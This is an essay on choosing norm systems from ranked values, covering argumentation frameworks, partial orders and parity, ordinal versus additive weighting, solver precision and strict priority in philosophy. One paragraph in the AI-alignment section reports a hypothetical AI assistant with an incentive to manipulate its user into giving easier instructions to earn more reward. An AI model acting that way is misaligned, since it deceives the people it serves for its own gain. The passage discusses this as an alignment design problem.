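A and B attack each other because their norms are mutually exclusive, and each audience accepts the one that promotes its preferred value. Both audiences accept the luggage rule, but for different reasons. If safety comes first, D's attack on C fails. If free movement comes first, the attack would succeed if E did not defeat D. Since D and E both appeal to free movement, no ordering of the values can protect D from E.

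Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson, in *Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation*, call an argument objectively acceptable if it is acceptable under every order of the values. C and E are objectively acceptable. A and B are only subjectively acceptable, because each is acceptable under some orders but not others.

An audience with no preference between the two values can accept either {A, C, E} or {B, C, E}, so it has settled the luggage question but not the border question. The number of arguments on one side makes no difference in value-based argumentation, whereas anti-lex-cel counts the norms in each system when two values tie. That is why three safety checks prevailed over free crossing in the original example.

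The basic model is crude in other ways. Without argument E, an audience that puts free movement first would have to reject the luggage rule, even if the delay were slight and the danger serious. The model also allows each argument to promote only one value. Kaci and van der Torre (2007), in *Preference-based argumentation*, extend the theory to arguments that promote several.

Dunne and Bench-Capon note in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* that some questions that are typically hard to compute in Dung's model have efficient solutions once the audience is fixed. Testing objective acceptability by going through the possible value orders one at a time is much slower, since ten values have 3,628,800 orders even without ties.

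### Justifying a norm and justifying a breach

Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, argue that norms emerge when agents reason about what to do in light of their values. They model a society as a set of states. Joint actions lead from one state to another and promote or demote values, so what an agent achieves depends partly on what the others do.

Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper can illustrate how ranked values justify norms. The ant stores food all summer while the grasshopper plays, and in winter the ant lets the grasshopper starve. Playing brings pleasure but risks the player's life, so agents who rank life above pleasure have a reason to forbid it. The ban needs enforcement, so a second norm could forbid anyone to feed those who played. Because this second norm leads to deaths, it needs a further value to justify it, such as justice,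 ranked above the life of someone who chose to play. A society that ranks mercy above justice might instead require its members to grant a first request for food but forbid them to grant a second.

The same reasoning can justify breaking a norm. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon follow the philosopher R. M. Hare in treating moral reasoning as working out what to do in a particular situation. Norms may emerge from that reasoning but do not replace it.

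British drivers must keep left, a rule that serves both safety and progress. Suppose a parked lorry blocks the lane.

| Driver's choice | With an oncoming car | On an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Stay left and stop | the driver loses progress | the driver loses progress |
| Move to the right | the other driver has to stop, or the cars collide | no harm |
| Drive on the pavement | pedestrians may get hurt | pedestrians may get hurt |

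On an empty road, obeying the rule sacrifices progress and gains no safety. Moving right harms no value, so it is the best choice under every order of the values. The table also shows that driving on the pavement is a worse way to break the rule, since it would put pedestrians at risk for no benefit. When a car is coming, the choice depends on the order. Only a driver who puts progress above safety would move right and hope that the other car stops.

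Bench-Capon and Modgil represent exceptions by letting arguments attack attacks as well as other arguments. The duty to keep left attacks the argument for moving right, and the fact that the road is empty can attack that attack. The duty still applies in every other case. A designer who makes violations physically impossible loses this flexibility. For example, bollards that keep cars out of a park also keep out an ambulance responding to an emergency.

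Some breaches are harder to judge. Suppose the ant has promised the grasshopper food in return for singing, and the harvest fails. Giving up the food would kill the ant, and keeping it would break the promise and let the grasshopper starve. Reasonable people could defend either choice, depending on how they rank honesty against life, but nobody could reasonably defend keeping the food after a good harvest. A society's morality may therefore rule out some orders of the values and leave several others open, which a partial order can represent.

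### Why "neither is better" need not mean a tie

The philosophical case for partial orders rests on incommensurability, the lack of a common scale for measuring two values. Incommensurable values can still be easy to compare in extreme cases. For example, almost everyone would accept a minute's delay to prevent a bombing. They are hard to compare when each option is much better than the other in a different respect. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

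The small-improvement argument aims to show that such options are not tied. Suppose an official, after long thought, judges neither an open border nor a controlled one to be better. If they were tied, any improvement to one of them would make it the better option. Now add free drinking water to the arrivals hall of the open border. The official prefers the open border with water to the open border without it, but still does not prefer it to the controlled border. The judgements that would follow from a tie are:

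if open ~ controlled, and open with water ≻ open, then open with water ≻ controlled

The official accepts that water improves the open border but denies that this makes it better than the other border, so the two cannot have been tied. If two options are tied, a small improvement to one is enough to decide between them, as when one of two otherwise identical passport desks has a slightly shorter queue.

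One objection is that the official may not know which border is better. Someone who cannot tell which of two suitcases is heavier will probably still be unable to tell after adding a handkerchief to one of them, even though the two weights are comparable. Scales would settle the question about the suitcases, but an official might know every relevant fact about the borders and still find neither better. The argument is therefore more convincing about preferences, which people can usually report, than about which option really is better, since that could be a moral fact the official has missed.

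The philosopher Ruth Chang describes options like these as "on a par", which she considers a fourth way of being comparable, besides better, worse and equal. Her reasoning can be applied to the border. A border that opens for one hour a year is clearly worse than a well-run controlled border, so the two are comparable. Its opening hours could then be lengthened a little at a time until it is always open. It seems implausible that a small change in one respect could make two comparable options incomparable, so the open border and the controlled one must be comparable too. Since neither is better and they are not equal, they must be on a par. Sceptics can reply that reasoning by many small steps is unreliable, because it would also show that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains someone removes.

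For norm selection, distinguishing ties from parity matters more than distinguishing parity from incomparability. Anti-lex-cel breaks a tie between two norm systems as soon as one of them gains a norm, however minor. A partial order can leave two systems unranked even after one improves slightly, which anti-lex-cel cannot do.

### Incomplete preferences and reasons in AI alignment

The same dispute has reached AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. Tan and colleagues criticise the common use of a utility function to represent those values, because it assigns every outcome a number and so compares every pair. They say a person has a "preferential gap" between two options when the person neither prefers one to the other nor ranks them equally. They cite experiments in which people had such gaps and recommend representations that can leave pairs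 unranked, such as a separate score for each value.

Defenders of complete preferences argue that gaps in an agent's preferences make it exploitable. Suppose a country has an open border and drinking water. It has no preference between that and a controlled border, so it agrees to switch. It also has no preference between the controlled border and an open one without water, so it switches again and ends up with an option it considers worse than the one it started with. Tan and colleagues answer with the rule, from the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, of never accepting an option worse than one already turned down. The country could then make the first switch but would refuse the second. This protects the country but makes its choices depend on its history, so a legislature would have to remember what it had given up.

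Gaps in an agent's preferences may even be useful. Tan and colleagues consider an AI assistant that earns a reward for carrying out each instruction and prefers larger total rewards, which gives it an incentive to manipulate its user into giving easier instructions. An assistant with complete preferences within each task, but none between different sequences of tasks, would still do each task well and would have no such incentive. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

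They also describe how people make decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options separately by each value, then combine these evaluations as far as the context allows, and then decide using an order that may be incomplete. A parent or an employee may be willing to trade values off within that role without having a general exchange rate between them. On this account, an official could rank safety and free movement for one airport during one epidemic without ranking them in general.

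In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) raise an objection that applies to partial orders as well as complete ones. An order records what people prefer but not why. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another may want limits on harmful speech because it puts human dignity and safety first. A preference model gives the two groups opposite rankings, as if they differed in taste, and leaves out the reasons they could debate and perhaps reconcile. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value that include such reasons and the connections between values, though they describe this work as still mostly theoretical.

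Value-based argumentation partly answers this objection. It records why somebody supports a norm by linking each argument to the value at stake, but in its basic form it takes the order of the values as given.

### Many undominated systems and no choice

A legislature has to enact a norm system, but a partial order may not determine which one. A sound norm system is undominated if no other sound system ranks above it under every complete ranking that agrees with the partial order. If safety and free movement are uncompared in the seven-norm border example, three complete rankings agree with the partial order: free movement first, safety first, and a tie. Under the ordinal method of Serramia and colleagues, the undominated systems are the seven sound systems that would become unsound if any other norm were added: {n1} and six controlled borders.

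The other 18 sound systems are dominated because they are smaller, so the values do not affect the result. The six controlled borders tie under all three rankings, and the choice among them matters little. Nothing settles whether to open the border, the question the country most needs to answer.

The number of undominated systems can grow quickly. Suppose a country must settle ten questions, each by choosing between a norm that promotes free movement and one that promotes safety. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible systems. A system with more free-movement norms is better if free movement ranks first and worse if safety ranks first, so no system beats another under both rankings, and all 1,024 are undominated.

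Serramia and colleagues require a complete ranking because they want to know the preference between any two elements, and anti-lex-cel does need such a ranking. But that a method needs a preference is not evidence that the society has one. A legislature, for example, can choose one of two options without having ranked it above the other.

### Completing the order, adding a criterion or deliberating

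One way to reach a choice is to fill in the missing comparisons. Serramia and colleagues' 2018 numerical method did this by starting from partial preferences and giving every value a utility. Any two utilities can be compared, so the method also compared values that the society had left uncompared.

*An Extension-Based Argument-Ranking Semantics* (Bengel, Buraglio and colleagues, 2025) uses lex-cel to rank the arguments in a debate by how often they appear in the most plausible sets of arguments. The method needs no utilities. Because the sets are only partially ordered, the paper gives each set a rank, which is one more than the length of the longest chain of strictly better sets above it, and then applies lex-cel to these ranks as usual. The original axiomatic characterisation of lex-cel no longer holds in this setting, but the rule still satisfies independence of the worst set.

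A designer could give ranks to uncompared values in the same way, but irrelevant additions could then change the result. If safety and free movement are uncompared and nothing is above either, both have rank 1. All seven border norms then tie, and the country gets three safety checks. Suppose the country adds health, ranks it above safety and leaves it uncompared with free movement. A duty to keep a doctor at the airport promotes health and conflicts with no other norm. Safety falls to rank 2 while free movement stays at rank 1, so n1 now ranks above every safety norm and the border opens, even though the country still hasn't compared free movement with safety.

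Completing the order can also exclude compromises. In the example with ten questions, putting either value first produces ten norms for that value and none for the other. The 1,022 mixed systems are best only if the values tie, and then all 1,024 systems are equally good. A country that wants five norms of each kind cannot get that result from any ranking of the two values.

The official can add a second criterion, such as cost, without changing the order of the values. This works well for the six controlled borders, where the country can reasonably choose the cheapest. It is harder to justify between an open and a controlled border, because a difference of one euro would then decide the matter. That would treat the two options as tied, and according to the small-improvement argument they are not. The official could let cost decide only when the difference is large, but would then have to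 say how large, and smaller differences would leave the choice open.

People can try to supply the missing comparison between values by deliberating and giving reasons. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon extend value-based argumentation so that people can argue about the order of the values as well as about what to do. The debate can then produce an order, and it includes the reasons that Edelman and colleagues find missing from preference orders. For example, someone might argue during an epidemic that safety should come first because infections are spreading faster than the authorities can trace them. That argument would no longer hold once the epidemic ended.

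Past decisions can also guide deliberation. A court that chooses between two values sets a precedent, and researchers in AI and law have developed ways to infer an order of values from a series of cases. Border officials could likewise treat earlier decisions as evidence of the society's priorities, though only for similar cases.

Even a thorough debate may leave two options on a par. A debate among many people may also end in disagreement, which raises the separate problem of combining their orders. When a single decision maker faces parity, a commitment can still provide a reason to choose one option. Tan and colleagues count acts of will, such as the intention to pursue a particular career, among people's reasons for action. A country could similarly commit to open borders without claiming they are better than controlled ones, and cite that commitment when deciding on its next border rule.

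## Whether a value ordering avoids numbers

In the ordinal method, a decision maker provides only an order of the values and a record of which norms promote which values. But to solve the selection problem, Serramia and colleagues give every norm a weight and look for the sound norm system with the highest total, as in the additive method. Whether the two methods differ only in which numbers they use depends on where the weights come from and what their sizes mean.

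### Why nobody writes out the ranking

Anti-lex-cel ranks every norm system, and n candidate norms form 2ⁿ systems. Seven norms form only 128, but 60 norms form so many that a computer examining a billion systems per second would need more than 36 years. The 1,411 proposals that Parlement et Citoyens collected would form a 425-digit number of systems. Ranking only the sound systems does not help if the computer has to test every system to find them.

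An optimisation solver can discard many systems at once. In the border example with free movement first, free crossing (n1) gets a weight of 7 and each of the six safety norms gets 1. Systems without n1 total at most 6, so once the solver has found {n1}, it can discard all 64 of them. Some problems are still hard, such as when all norms tie and some exclude each other. The solver must then find the largest set of compatible norms, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

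### From classes to weights

Let Ξ₁, Ξ₂, …, Ξᵣ be the classes of equally preferred norms, from most to least preferred. A norm in the lowest class weighs 1. A norm in any other class weighs one more than all the norms in lower classes together:

wᵢ = 1 + |Ξᵢ₊₁|·wᵢ₊₁ + … + |Ξᵣ|·wᵣ

The 2017 formula for utilities is similar but adds up values instead of norms, so n1 gets a utility of 2 no matter how many safety norms there are. In the scholarship example, the eight students have weights of 72, 36, 12, 12, 4, 4, 2 and 1, from best to worst. The best student's weight is one more than the other seven combined.

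These totals put norm systems in exactly the order that anti-lex-cel gives them. Suppose Ω ranks above Ω′, and let k be the highest class from which they contain different numbers of norms. The classes above k add the same amount to both totals. Ω has at least one more norm from class k, which adds at least wₖ more to its total. All the norms in lower classes together weigh only wₖ − 1, so Ω's total is higher by at least 1. If two systems tie in the ranking, they have equally many norms from every class and therefore equal totals. A system with a higher total must therefore rank higher, since a tie would make the totals equal and a lower rank would make its total lower.

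The solver also needs the soundness conditions, which take the same form as in the 2018 program. For the border example, with a variable xᵢ for each norm nᵢ, the program is:

maximise 7x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + x₇

| Condition for a sound norm system | Constraints |
|---|---|
| No two norms are exclusive | x₁ + xᵢ ≤ 1 for each i from 2 to 7 |
| No two norms are substitutable | x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 |
| No norm appears with its ancestor | x₅ + x₆ ≤ 1 and x₅ + x₇ ≤ 1 |
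| The direct successors of a norm do not all appear | x₆ + x₇ < 2 |

The solution is {n1}, with a total of 7. The best sound systems without n1 total 3. The system {n1, n2, n4} would total 9, but it breaks the constraints on exclusive norms. If safety ranks first, n1 weighs 1 and each safety norm weighs 2, so the six systems with three safety norms tie for first with a total of 6 each.

The program has one variable per norm, and the weights depend only on the sizes of the classes. In their 2021 version, Serramia and colleagues allow any feasibility conditions that a designer can write as linear or quadratic constraints.

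### How fast the weights grow

Suppose there are r classes of k norms each. Moving up one class adds k norms of weight wᵢ₊₁ to the sum in the formula, so:

wᵢ = wᵢ₊₁ + k·wᵢ₊₁ = (k + 1)·wᵢ₊₁

A norm in the lowest class has a weight of 1, so a norm in class i has a weight of (k + 1)ʳ⁻ⁱ. With ten classes of nine norms (r = 10, k = 9), a norm in the top class weighs 10⁹, or one billion, and a system's total is its profile read as a ten-digit number. For example, a system with two norms from the top class, five from the third and one from the last totals 2,050,000,001. Comparing two totals digit by digit from the left is the same as comparing the profiles lexicographically, so the weights reproduce the lexicographic ranking.

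For a given number of norms n, the top weight is greatest when no norms tie, at 2ⁿ⁻¹, which passes one million at 21 norms. Weights can grow this large even with a short list of values. Under the 2021 method, six values in a strict order can sort norms into 63 classes, because each combination of promoted values has its own profile. Even with one norm in each class, the top norm would weigh about 4.6 quintillion.

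Solvers can lose accuracy with such numbers because they store each one with limited precision. For example, Gurobi, which makes a widely used solver, notes that standard double-precision arithmetic evaluates 10¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷ as 10¹⁰. Gurobi's *Multiple Objectives* advises against weights above one million. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* shows the wider problem by rescaling the variables of a test problem, which in theory leaves its solution unchanged. With factors of up to 10⁷, the solver took 16,200 steps instead of 1,022 and warned that its solution violated the constraints. With factors of up to 10⁸, it wrongly reported that the problem had no optimal solution. That test changed the constraints as well as the objective, whereas steep norm weights affect only the objective.

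Besides rounding, early stopping is a risk, because solvers can stop once they have proved that their answer is close enough to the best possible one. In the example with ten classes, suppose the best system contains a norm from the top class. A solver that accepts any total within 0.01% of the best could then leave out every norm from the five lowest classes, because together they contribute at most 99,999.

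Gurobi recommends making such multipliers as small as possible, and the soundness conditions often allow much smaller ones. A sound border system contains at most three safety norms, so a weight of 4 for n1 is enough to rank the sound systems correctly. In general, a designer can replace the size of each class in the formula with the largest number of norms from that class that a sound system can contain. If a sound system can contain only one norm from each of the ten classes, the top weight falls from one billion to 512.

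### Optimising one class at a time

A designer can avoid steep weights by solving a series of smaller problems. The solver first finds the largest number of top-class norms that a sound system can contain. It then fixes this number as a constraint and maximises the number of norms from the next class, and so on. In the border example with free movement ranked first, the first pass fixes x₁ = 1. The second pass maximises x₂ + … + x₇ and finds that none of these norms can join n1. Every norm has a weight of 1 in its own pass, and the answer is the same as before.

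Commercial solvers support this procedure. Gurobi runs one pass for each priority level, and IBM's *Specifying multiple objective problems* describes a similar feature in CPLEX that requires priorities but no weights. By default, Gurobi may let a later pass lower an earlier result slightly, within the accuracy to which it solved the earlier pass. This is harmless as long as the permitted loss is less than one norm, since a system cannot contain part of a norm. A designer can also permit larger losses, but would then have to specify how many higher-ranked norms the society may give up.

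Airlines face the same choice when they schedule pilots by seniority. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (Tellache, Meunier and Parmentier, 2022) studies airlines that give the most senior pilot the best possible schedule, then the second most senior, and so on. With m pilots and whole-number scores below M, giving pilot i a weight of Mᵐ⁻ⁱ would enforce this order. Earlier researchers found that limited numerical precision made such weights unusable for realistic numbers of pilots, and concluded that the solver had to serve one pilot at a time. One exact method of this kind, tested on eight cases with 17 to 91 pilots, took more than five days on the hardest. Tellache and colleagues instead changed the algorithm so that it compares whole lists of scores lexicographically. It solved most of their realistic cases, with up to 100 pilots, in about an hour.

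A weighted sum sometimes works better than optimising goals one at a time in separate passes. Kidney exchange programmes arrange swaps between patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them, and many pursue several goals in order of priority. *Maximum Matchings in Graphs for Allocating Kidney Paired Donation* (2017) explains that fast matching algorithms can handle weights but have no obvious way to handle the constraints that successive passes add. The survey *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) describes a study that put the number of transplants first and the number of separate exchanges second. The study's results seemed better with a single weighted objective than with separate passes. Both approaches have the same optimal solutions in theory, so the advantage was presumably computational.

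For norm selection, the choice between weights and passes is therefore technical. The steep weights are convenient, but a designer can get the same norm system by counting norms class by class.

### Orders and utility functions

In utility theory, a utility function represents a ranking if it gives a higher number to whatever ranks higher and equal numbers to items that tie. Every ranking of a finite set has such a function, which can be built by numbering the ranks from the bottom up, starting at 0.

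In the border example, with free movement first, the 128 norm systems fall into 14 classes. The empty system has a total of 0, systems with one to six safety norms but not n1 have totals of 1 to 6, and systems with n1 have totals of 7 to 13. The total of {n1} is 7 because seven classes rank below it. Under the original formula, a system's total is always the number of classes ranked below it.

A utility function of this kind only ranks options, so any change to its totals that preserves their order leaves it equivalent. Squaring the totals would turn 7 and 3 into 49 and 9 without changing the ranking, so the size of the difference between two totals has no meaning. Changing the unit or zero point of cardinal utilities is harmless, as with converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but squaring them would destroy information about how much better one option is than another.

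A calculation can also use numbers only to record an order. Serramia and colleagues show that when no norms tie, anti-lex-cel is equivalent to listing the utilities of each system's norms from highest to lowest, filling the remaining places with zeros, and comparing the lists lexicographically. Suppose norm a ranks above b, and b above c, with utilities of 3, 2 and 1. Then {a} becomes (3, 0, 0) and ranks above {b, c}, which becomes (2, 1, 0). Raising a's utility to 100 doesn't change this ranking. Adding the utilities instead would make the two systems tie at 3 with the original numbers, but put {a} ahead by 100 to 3 after the increase.

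Every ranking of a finite set has a utility function, so the existence of one for norm systems reveals little about the ordinal method. It is more significant that this function is a sum of separate weights for each norm, because many rankings have no such function. Suppose an official thinks that enacting both a customs form and a duty on officers to read it is better than enacting neither, but that enacting either alone is worse than enacting neither. In a sum, each norm would need a negative weight, but the two weights would have to add up to a positive number, which is impossible. Neither the ordinal method nor the additive one can therefore produce this official's ranking.

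The encoding also relies on counting whole norms. In 1954 Gérard Debreu showed that a lexicographic order over pairs of real numbers has no utility function. Suppose an official could measure how far any border policy serves free movement and safety, each as a real number from 0 to 1, and considered safety only when two policies served free movement equally. For every level x of free movement, the policy (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so a utility function would have to assign it a higher number, leaving a gap between the two. Gaps for different levels could not overlap, because any policy with more free movement ranks above any policy with less. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions between 0 and 1, so no such function exists.

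If free movement ranks above safety and a weighted sum gives them weights of 1,000 and 1, a lead of 0.0001 on free movement adds only 0.1, so a lead of 0.5 on safety outweighs it. A higher weight on free movement would still fail for small enough leads. Counting whole norms avoids this problem because the smallest possible lead is one norm. A finite list of systems with fractional degrees would also have a smallest lead, and the designer could choose a weight large enough for it.

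Tellache and colleagues describe work by Cococcioni and colleagues, who gave lower-priority goals infinitesimal weights instead of ordinary numbers, so that no finite amount of a lower goal can add up to one unit of a higher one. Their largest example had 200 goals and took about 32 hours to solve.

### What the ordinal method avoids

The claim that a method avoids numbers can mean that it does not ask people for them, does not compute with them, or attaches no meaning to their sizes.

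Like the additive school's 2017 utilities, the ordinal method asks people only for an order of the values, not for numbers. It still computes with numbers, because the solver counts norms even when it works one class at a time, and counting treats all the norms in a class as equally valuable.

The methods differ mainly in how much the sizes of the weights matter. Under the 2017 utilities, {n1} loses to three safety checks by 2 to 3. If free movement had a utility of 4 instead of 2, {n1} would win, although the order of the values would be the same. The result therefore depends on the formula assigning a utility of 2. In the ordinal method, any weight above 6 for n1 gives the same ranking of all 128 systems, so its weight of 7 does not mean that free crossing is seven times as valuable as an ID check. If someone proposes a seventh safety norm, the weight of n1 rises to 8, even though nobody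 values free movement more than before.

The critic is still partly right, because any additive weights that reproduce the method's ranking must make n1 worth more than all six safety norms combined, although the official never stated a ratio. The ordinal method avoids an exact ratio, but its ranking rule imposes a minimum one. An order of the values cannot settle whether such steep weights are morally right.

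The exact size of the weights also matters if a designer combines the totals with another quantity. Suppose an open border costs €5 million, the three checks cost nothing, and the designer subtracts the cost in millions from each total. With a weight of 7, the open border scores 2 and loses to the checks, which score 3. With a weight of 100, it scores 95 and wins. Both weights represent the same ranking of norm systems, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice between them. A designer can instead account for cost by setting a budget or giving cost its own priority level, since neither depends on the size of the totals.

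## Whether many small gains may outweigh a large one

If a country ranks free movement above safety and gives them utilities of 2 and 1, the additive method selects the three border checks in {n3, n4, n5}, which score 3 in total, over free crossing, {n1}, which scores 2. The ordinal method selects {n1}. Serramia and colleagues conclude that the additive method does not always find the most value-aligned norm system. But they define that system as the one their own ranking puts first, so any method that selects a different system fails by definition. A fair comparison needs cases that people can judge without assuming either method is correct.

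### Mediocre norms

In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar attribute the additive result to "mediocre" norms. These norms neither promote nor demote the most preferred values, but each has a small positive utility because it promotes other values. Enough of them can together outscore a norm that promotes the most preferred value. Serramia and colleagues attribute this to addition itself, and expect the same problem in any method that adds up utilities.

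A defender of numbers can reply that the chosen weights are at fault. A sound border system contains at most three safety norms, so any utility above 3 for free movement would open the border. The ordinal ranking can also be written as a sum of weights, as in its integer program. The weights in the 2018 formula are much closer together. If its random amounts are set to 1, each value in a strict order is worth one more than the value below it. No value is then worth more than twice the next one down, so three norms for the second value always outweigh one norm for the first.

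This reply does not fully answer the objection. If the designer fixes the utilities before seeing the candidates, enough lesser norms will outweigh any norm for the top value. With a utility of 1,000 for free movement and 1 for safety, 1,001 safety norms outweigh one norm for free movement. The ordinal method avoids this only because its weights grow with the list of candidates. The schools therefore disagree about whether there should be any fixed ratio between the weights of different values.

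Calling a norm "mediocre" also assumes part of the answer, because the label depends on how a country ranks its values. A security check that keeps bombs off aircraft is a mediocre norm in a country that ranks free movement first and an excellent one in a country that ranks safety first, though it prevents explosions equally well in both.

### One norm against fifty

Suppose a border has fifty candidate safety norms, each obliging officers to search bags for a different danger, such as explosives, nerve agents or infected meat. Another norm permits travellers to keep their bags closed, which saves each of them a minute but is incompatible with all fifty searches. If free movement ranks above safety, the ordinal method enacts the permission, and would do so even if it ruled out five thousand searches. Ordered labels do not help, because each search slightly delays travellers and the method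 with labels therefore discards all fifty as harmful.

Few people who rank free movement above safety would accept this. An official could put safety first instead, but the method would then require any search that made travellers slightly safer, however long it took. Neither order can express the view that a one-minute search for explosives is justified but a three-hour search for penknives is not.

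In another case, life ranks first and punctuality second. The budget can pay for either a duty to keep a doctor at the border or fifty duties that each shorten the queue by a few seconds. The ordinal method selects the doctor, and nearly everyone would agree. If life and punctuality again have utilities of 2 and 1, the doctor scores 2 and the punctuality duties score 50 in total, so adding utilities favors the punctuality duties.

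A method cannot distinguish the two cases if it uses only the order of the values, which norms promote which values, and which norms can be in force together. In both cases, one norm serves the top value, fifty serve the second, and the society cannot have both the one and the fifty. If the searches should take priority in the first case and the doctor in the second, no method can get both cases right from that information alone. A numerical method can if the official supplies suitable numbers, such as a very low degree of promotion for the closed bags and a very high utility for life.

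### Splitting values and norms

The outcome can also depend on how the designer divides the values and the norms. In the table, when the designer splits free movement into movement of people and movement of goods, free crossing promotes both. The additive scores again use 1 for the random amounts in the 2018 formula, and tied values get equal utilities. The ordinal results use the 2021 method, which counts the values each norm promotes.

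| Border example | Additive score of free crossing against the checks | Additive choice | Ordinal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free movement first | 2 to 3 | checks | open |
| The same, with free movement split into two values, ranked first and second | 5 to 3 | open | open |
| Free movement and safety tied | 1 to 3 | checks | checks |
| The same, with free movement split and all three values tied | 2 to 3 | checks | open |
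| Free movement first, with a security check as the only safety norm | 2 to 1 | open | open |
| The same, with the security check split into three duties | 2 to 3 | checks | open |

Splitting free movement into two ranked values reverses the additive result, although nobody cares more about free movement than before. The ordinal result stays the same. When the values tie, the split reverses the ordinal result instead. Free crossing then promotes two tied values while each check promotes only one, so free crossing ranks above every check and no number of checks can outweigh it.

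The last two rows favour the ordinal method, since nobody can defeat a higher-ranked norm by splitting a lower-ranked one. But splitting a norm that serves the top value is very effective. Suppose free movement is the top value and two rival plans each contain one permission that serves it, while the first plan also contains ten safety norms. If the drafter of the second plan splits its permission into one to enter and one to leave, the second plan wins, because it now has two norms serving the top value and the first plan has one.

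A designer who uses numerical weights can correct for splitting. If three duties replace one security check, each can get a third of the check's degree of promotion, and if free movement is split into two parts, they can share its utility. A designer who records only whether a norm promotes a value can't make this correction, because a yes or no can't be divided.

### Compensation in multi-criteria decisions

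Smaller gains can make up for a larger loss only if a method allows compensation, which Serramia and colleagues describe as trade-offs between criteria. Additive utilities allow such trade-offs, and other methods allow fewer or none. Serramia and colleagues suggest future work on alternatives to their own rule that would allow compensation.

In 1976 Peter Fishburn defined a preference between two options as noncompensatory if it depends only on which criteria favour each option, not on how much they favour it. The ordinal method fits this definition if each class of norms counts as one criterion, because a lead of one norm in the top class decides the comparison just as a lead of ten would.

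But a rule can fit Fishburn's definition and still let several lesser values together outweigh a greater one. Suppose free movement has four votes, safety three and privacy two, and each value's votes go to the plan that serves it better. A plan that is better for safety and privacy wins by five votes to four, however much worse it is for free movement. Such voting can produce cycles, so anti-lex-cel could not use its results directly. Still, the example shows that ignoring the size of gains and ignoring the number of lesser gains are separate choices. Being unable to measure how much a norm promotes a value gives an official a reason to ignore the size of gains, but not a reason to let one higher value override any number of lower ones.

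### Rawls's priority of liberty

The best-known defence of strict priority in political philosophy is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls puts equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, above the principles that govern opportunities, income and wealth. Under this order, which he calls lexical, a society may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty, never to make people richer. He argues that once a society is reasonably well off, further wealth matters less to its members than the liberties they need to pursue their own ways of life.

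Rawls gave liberty priority, but he held that a very poor society may limit some liberties if that is necessary to reach the point where everyone can enjoy them. He also argued that a society must be able to fully satisfy the first principle in a lexical order, or the later principles would never apply. Equal liberty can meet this condition, but maximising total happiness cannot. He accepted that a lexical order is in general only an approximation.

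The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued against Rawls in 1973 that liberties conflict, and that asking which arrangement contains more liberty does not settle the conflicts. Rules of debate, for example, limit when people may speak, and whether the limits are worthwhile depends on what the debate is for. Hart also thought that reasonable people might give up some political liberty for a time in return for a large material gain. Rawls later dropped the idea of maximising liberty and defended an adequate scheme of specific liberties.

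Rawls defended strict priority for a short list of liberties, whereas the ordinal method applies it between every two neighbouring classes, so a strict order of six values applies it five times. When Serramia and colleagues ranked values for Barcelona's city projects, they put culture above mobility and mobility above monuments. Someone could agree with Rawls about freedom of conscience and still think that several good bus lanes are worth more than one minor cultural project.

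### Headaches and lives

Philosophers have debated the same issue for goods and harms in general. John Stuart Mill held that people who know both higher and lower pleasures would not give up a higher one for any quantity of a lower one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, no matter how many people are watching.

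Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough minor harms can outweigh a death. In his example, a lower speed limit would save lives, but most people accept a higher one for convenience. A defender of Scanlon can answer that a speed limit spreads small risks over many drivers, while Jones is already suffering. Most norms also spread small risks over many people, so norm selection is closer to Norcross's example than to Jones's case.

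A further argument uses a series of harms, each slightly less bad than the one before: death, the loss of both legs, the loss of one leg, and so on down to a headache. Suppose that, at every step, a large enough number of the lesser harm is worse than any given number of the harm before it. Then enough losses of both legs are worse than one death, enough losses of one leg are worse than those, and eventually, by transitivity, enough headaches are worse than one death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either reject transitivity or accept that at some step, no number of the lesser harm can outweigh a large enough number of the slightly worse one. In *Millian Superiorities* (2005), Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that such a step is unavoidable, but that a single instance of the worse harm need not outweigh every number of the next.

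Numbers can also cap the total from lesser gains. Suppose each further norm for the second value counts half as much as the one before. Fifty of them then score 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never reaches 2, so a norm that fully serves a top value with a utility of 2 still outweighs them. The doctor therefore outweighs the fifty punctuality duties. If the permission to keep bags closed promotes free movement only to a degree of 0.1, it scores 0.2, and a single search outweighs it. This rule gets both cases right, but the official has to supply the degree and the rate at which gains shrink. Halving is also hard to justify for searches that each prevent a separate danger.

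### Strict priority on continuous measures

A legislature that put life strictly above convenience would have to keep lowering the speed limit as long as that saved any lives. Strict priority has this severe result because speed can change by tiny amounts. The ordinal method for norms avoids the problem because it counts whole norms, so systems often tie. In the border example, 24 of the 25 sound systems contain no norm for free movement, so they tie on that value and are ranked by safety.

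If the country measured average crossing time instead, two borders would almost never tie, so free movement would decide nearly every comparison and safety would rarely affect the ranking. A border with an average of 240.0 seconds would rank above one with 240.1 seconds, even if guards at the slower border found ten times as many weapons. A difference that small could also be a measurement error.

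### Tolerances in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn the most reward. In the lexicographic version, the program has several rewards ranked by priority, such as safety first and speed second. It estimates each action's long-run value from noisy experience, so its estimates for equally good actions are rarely identical.

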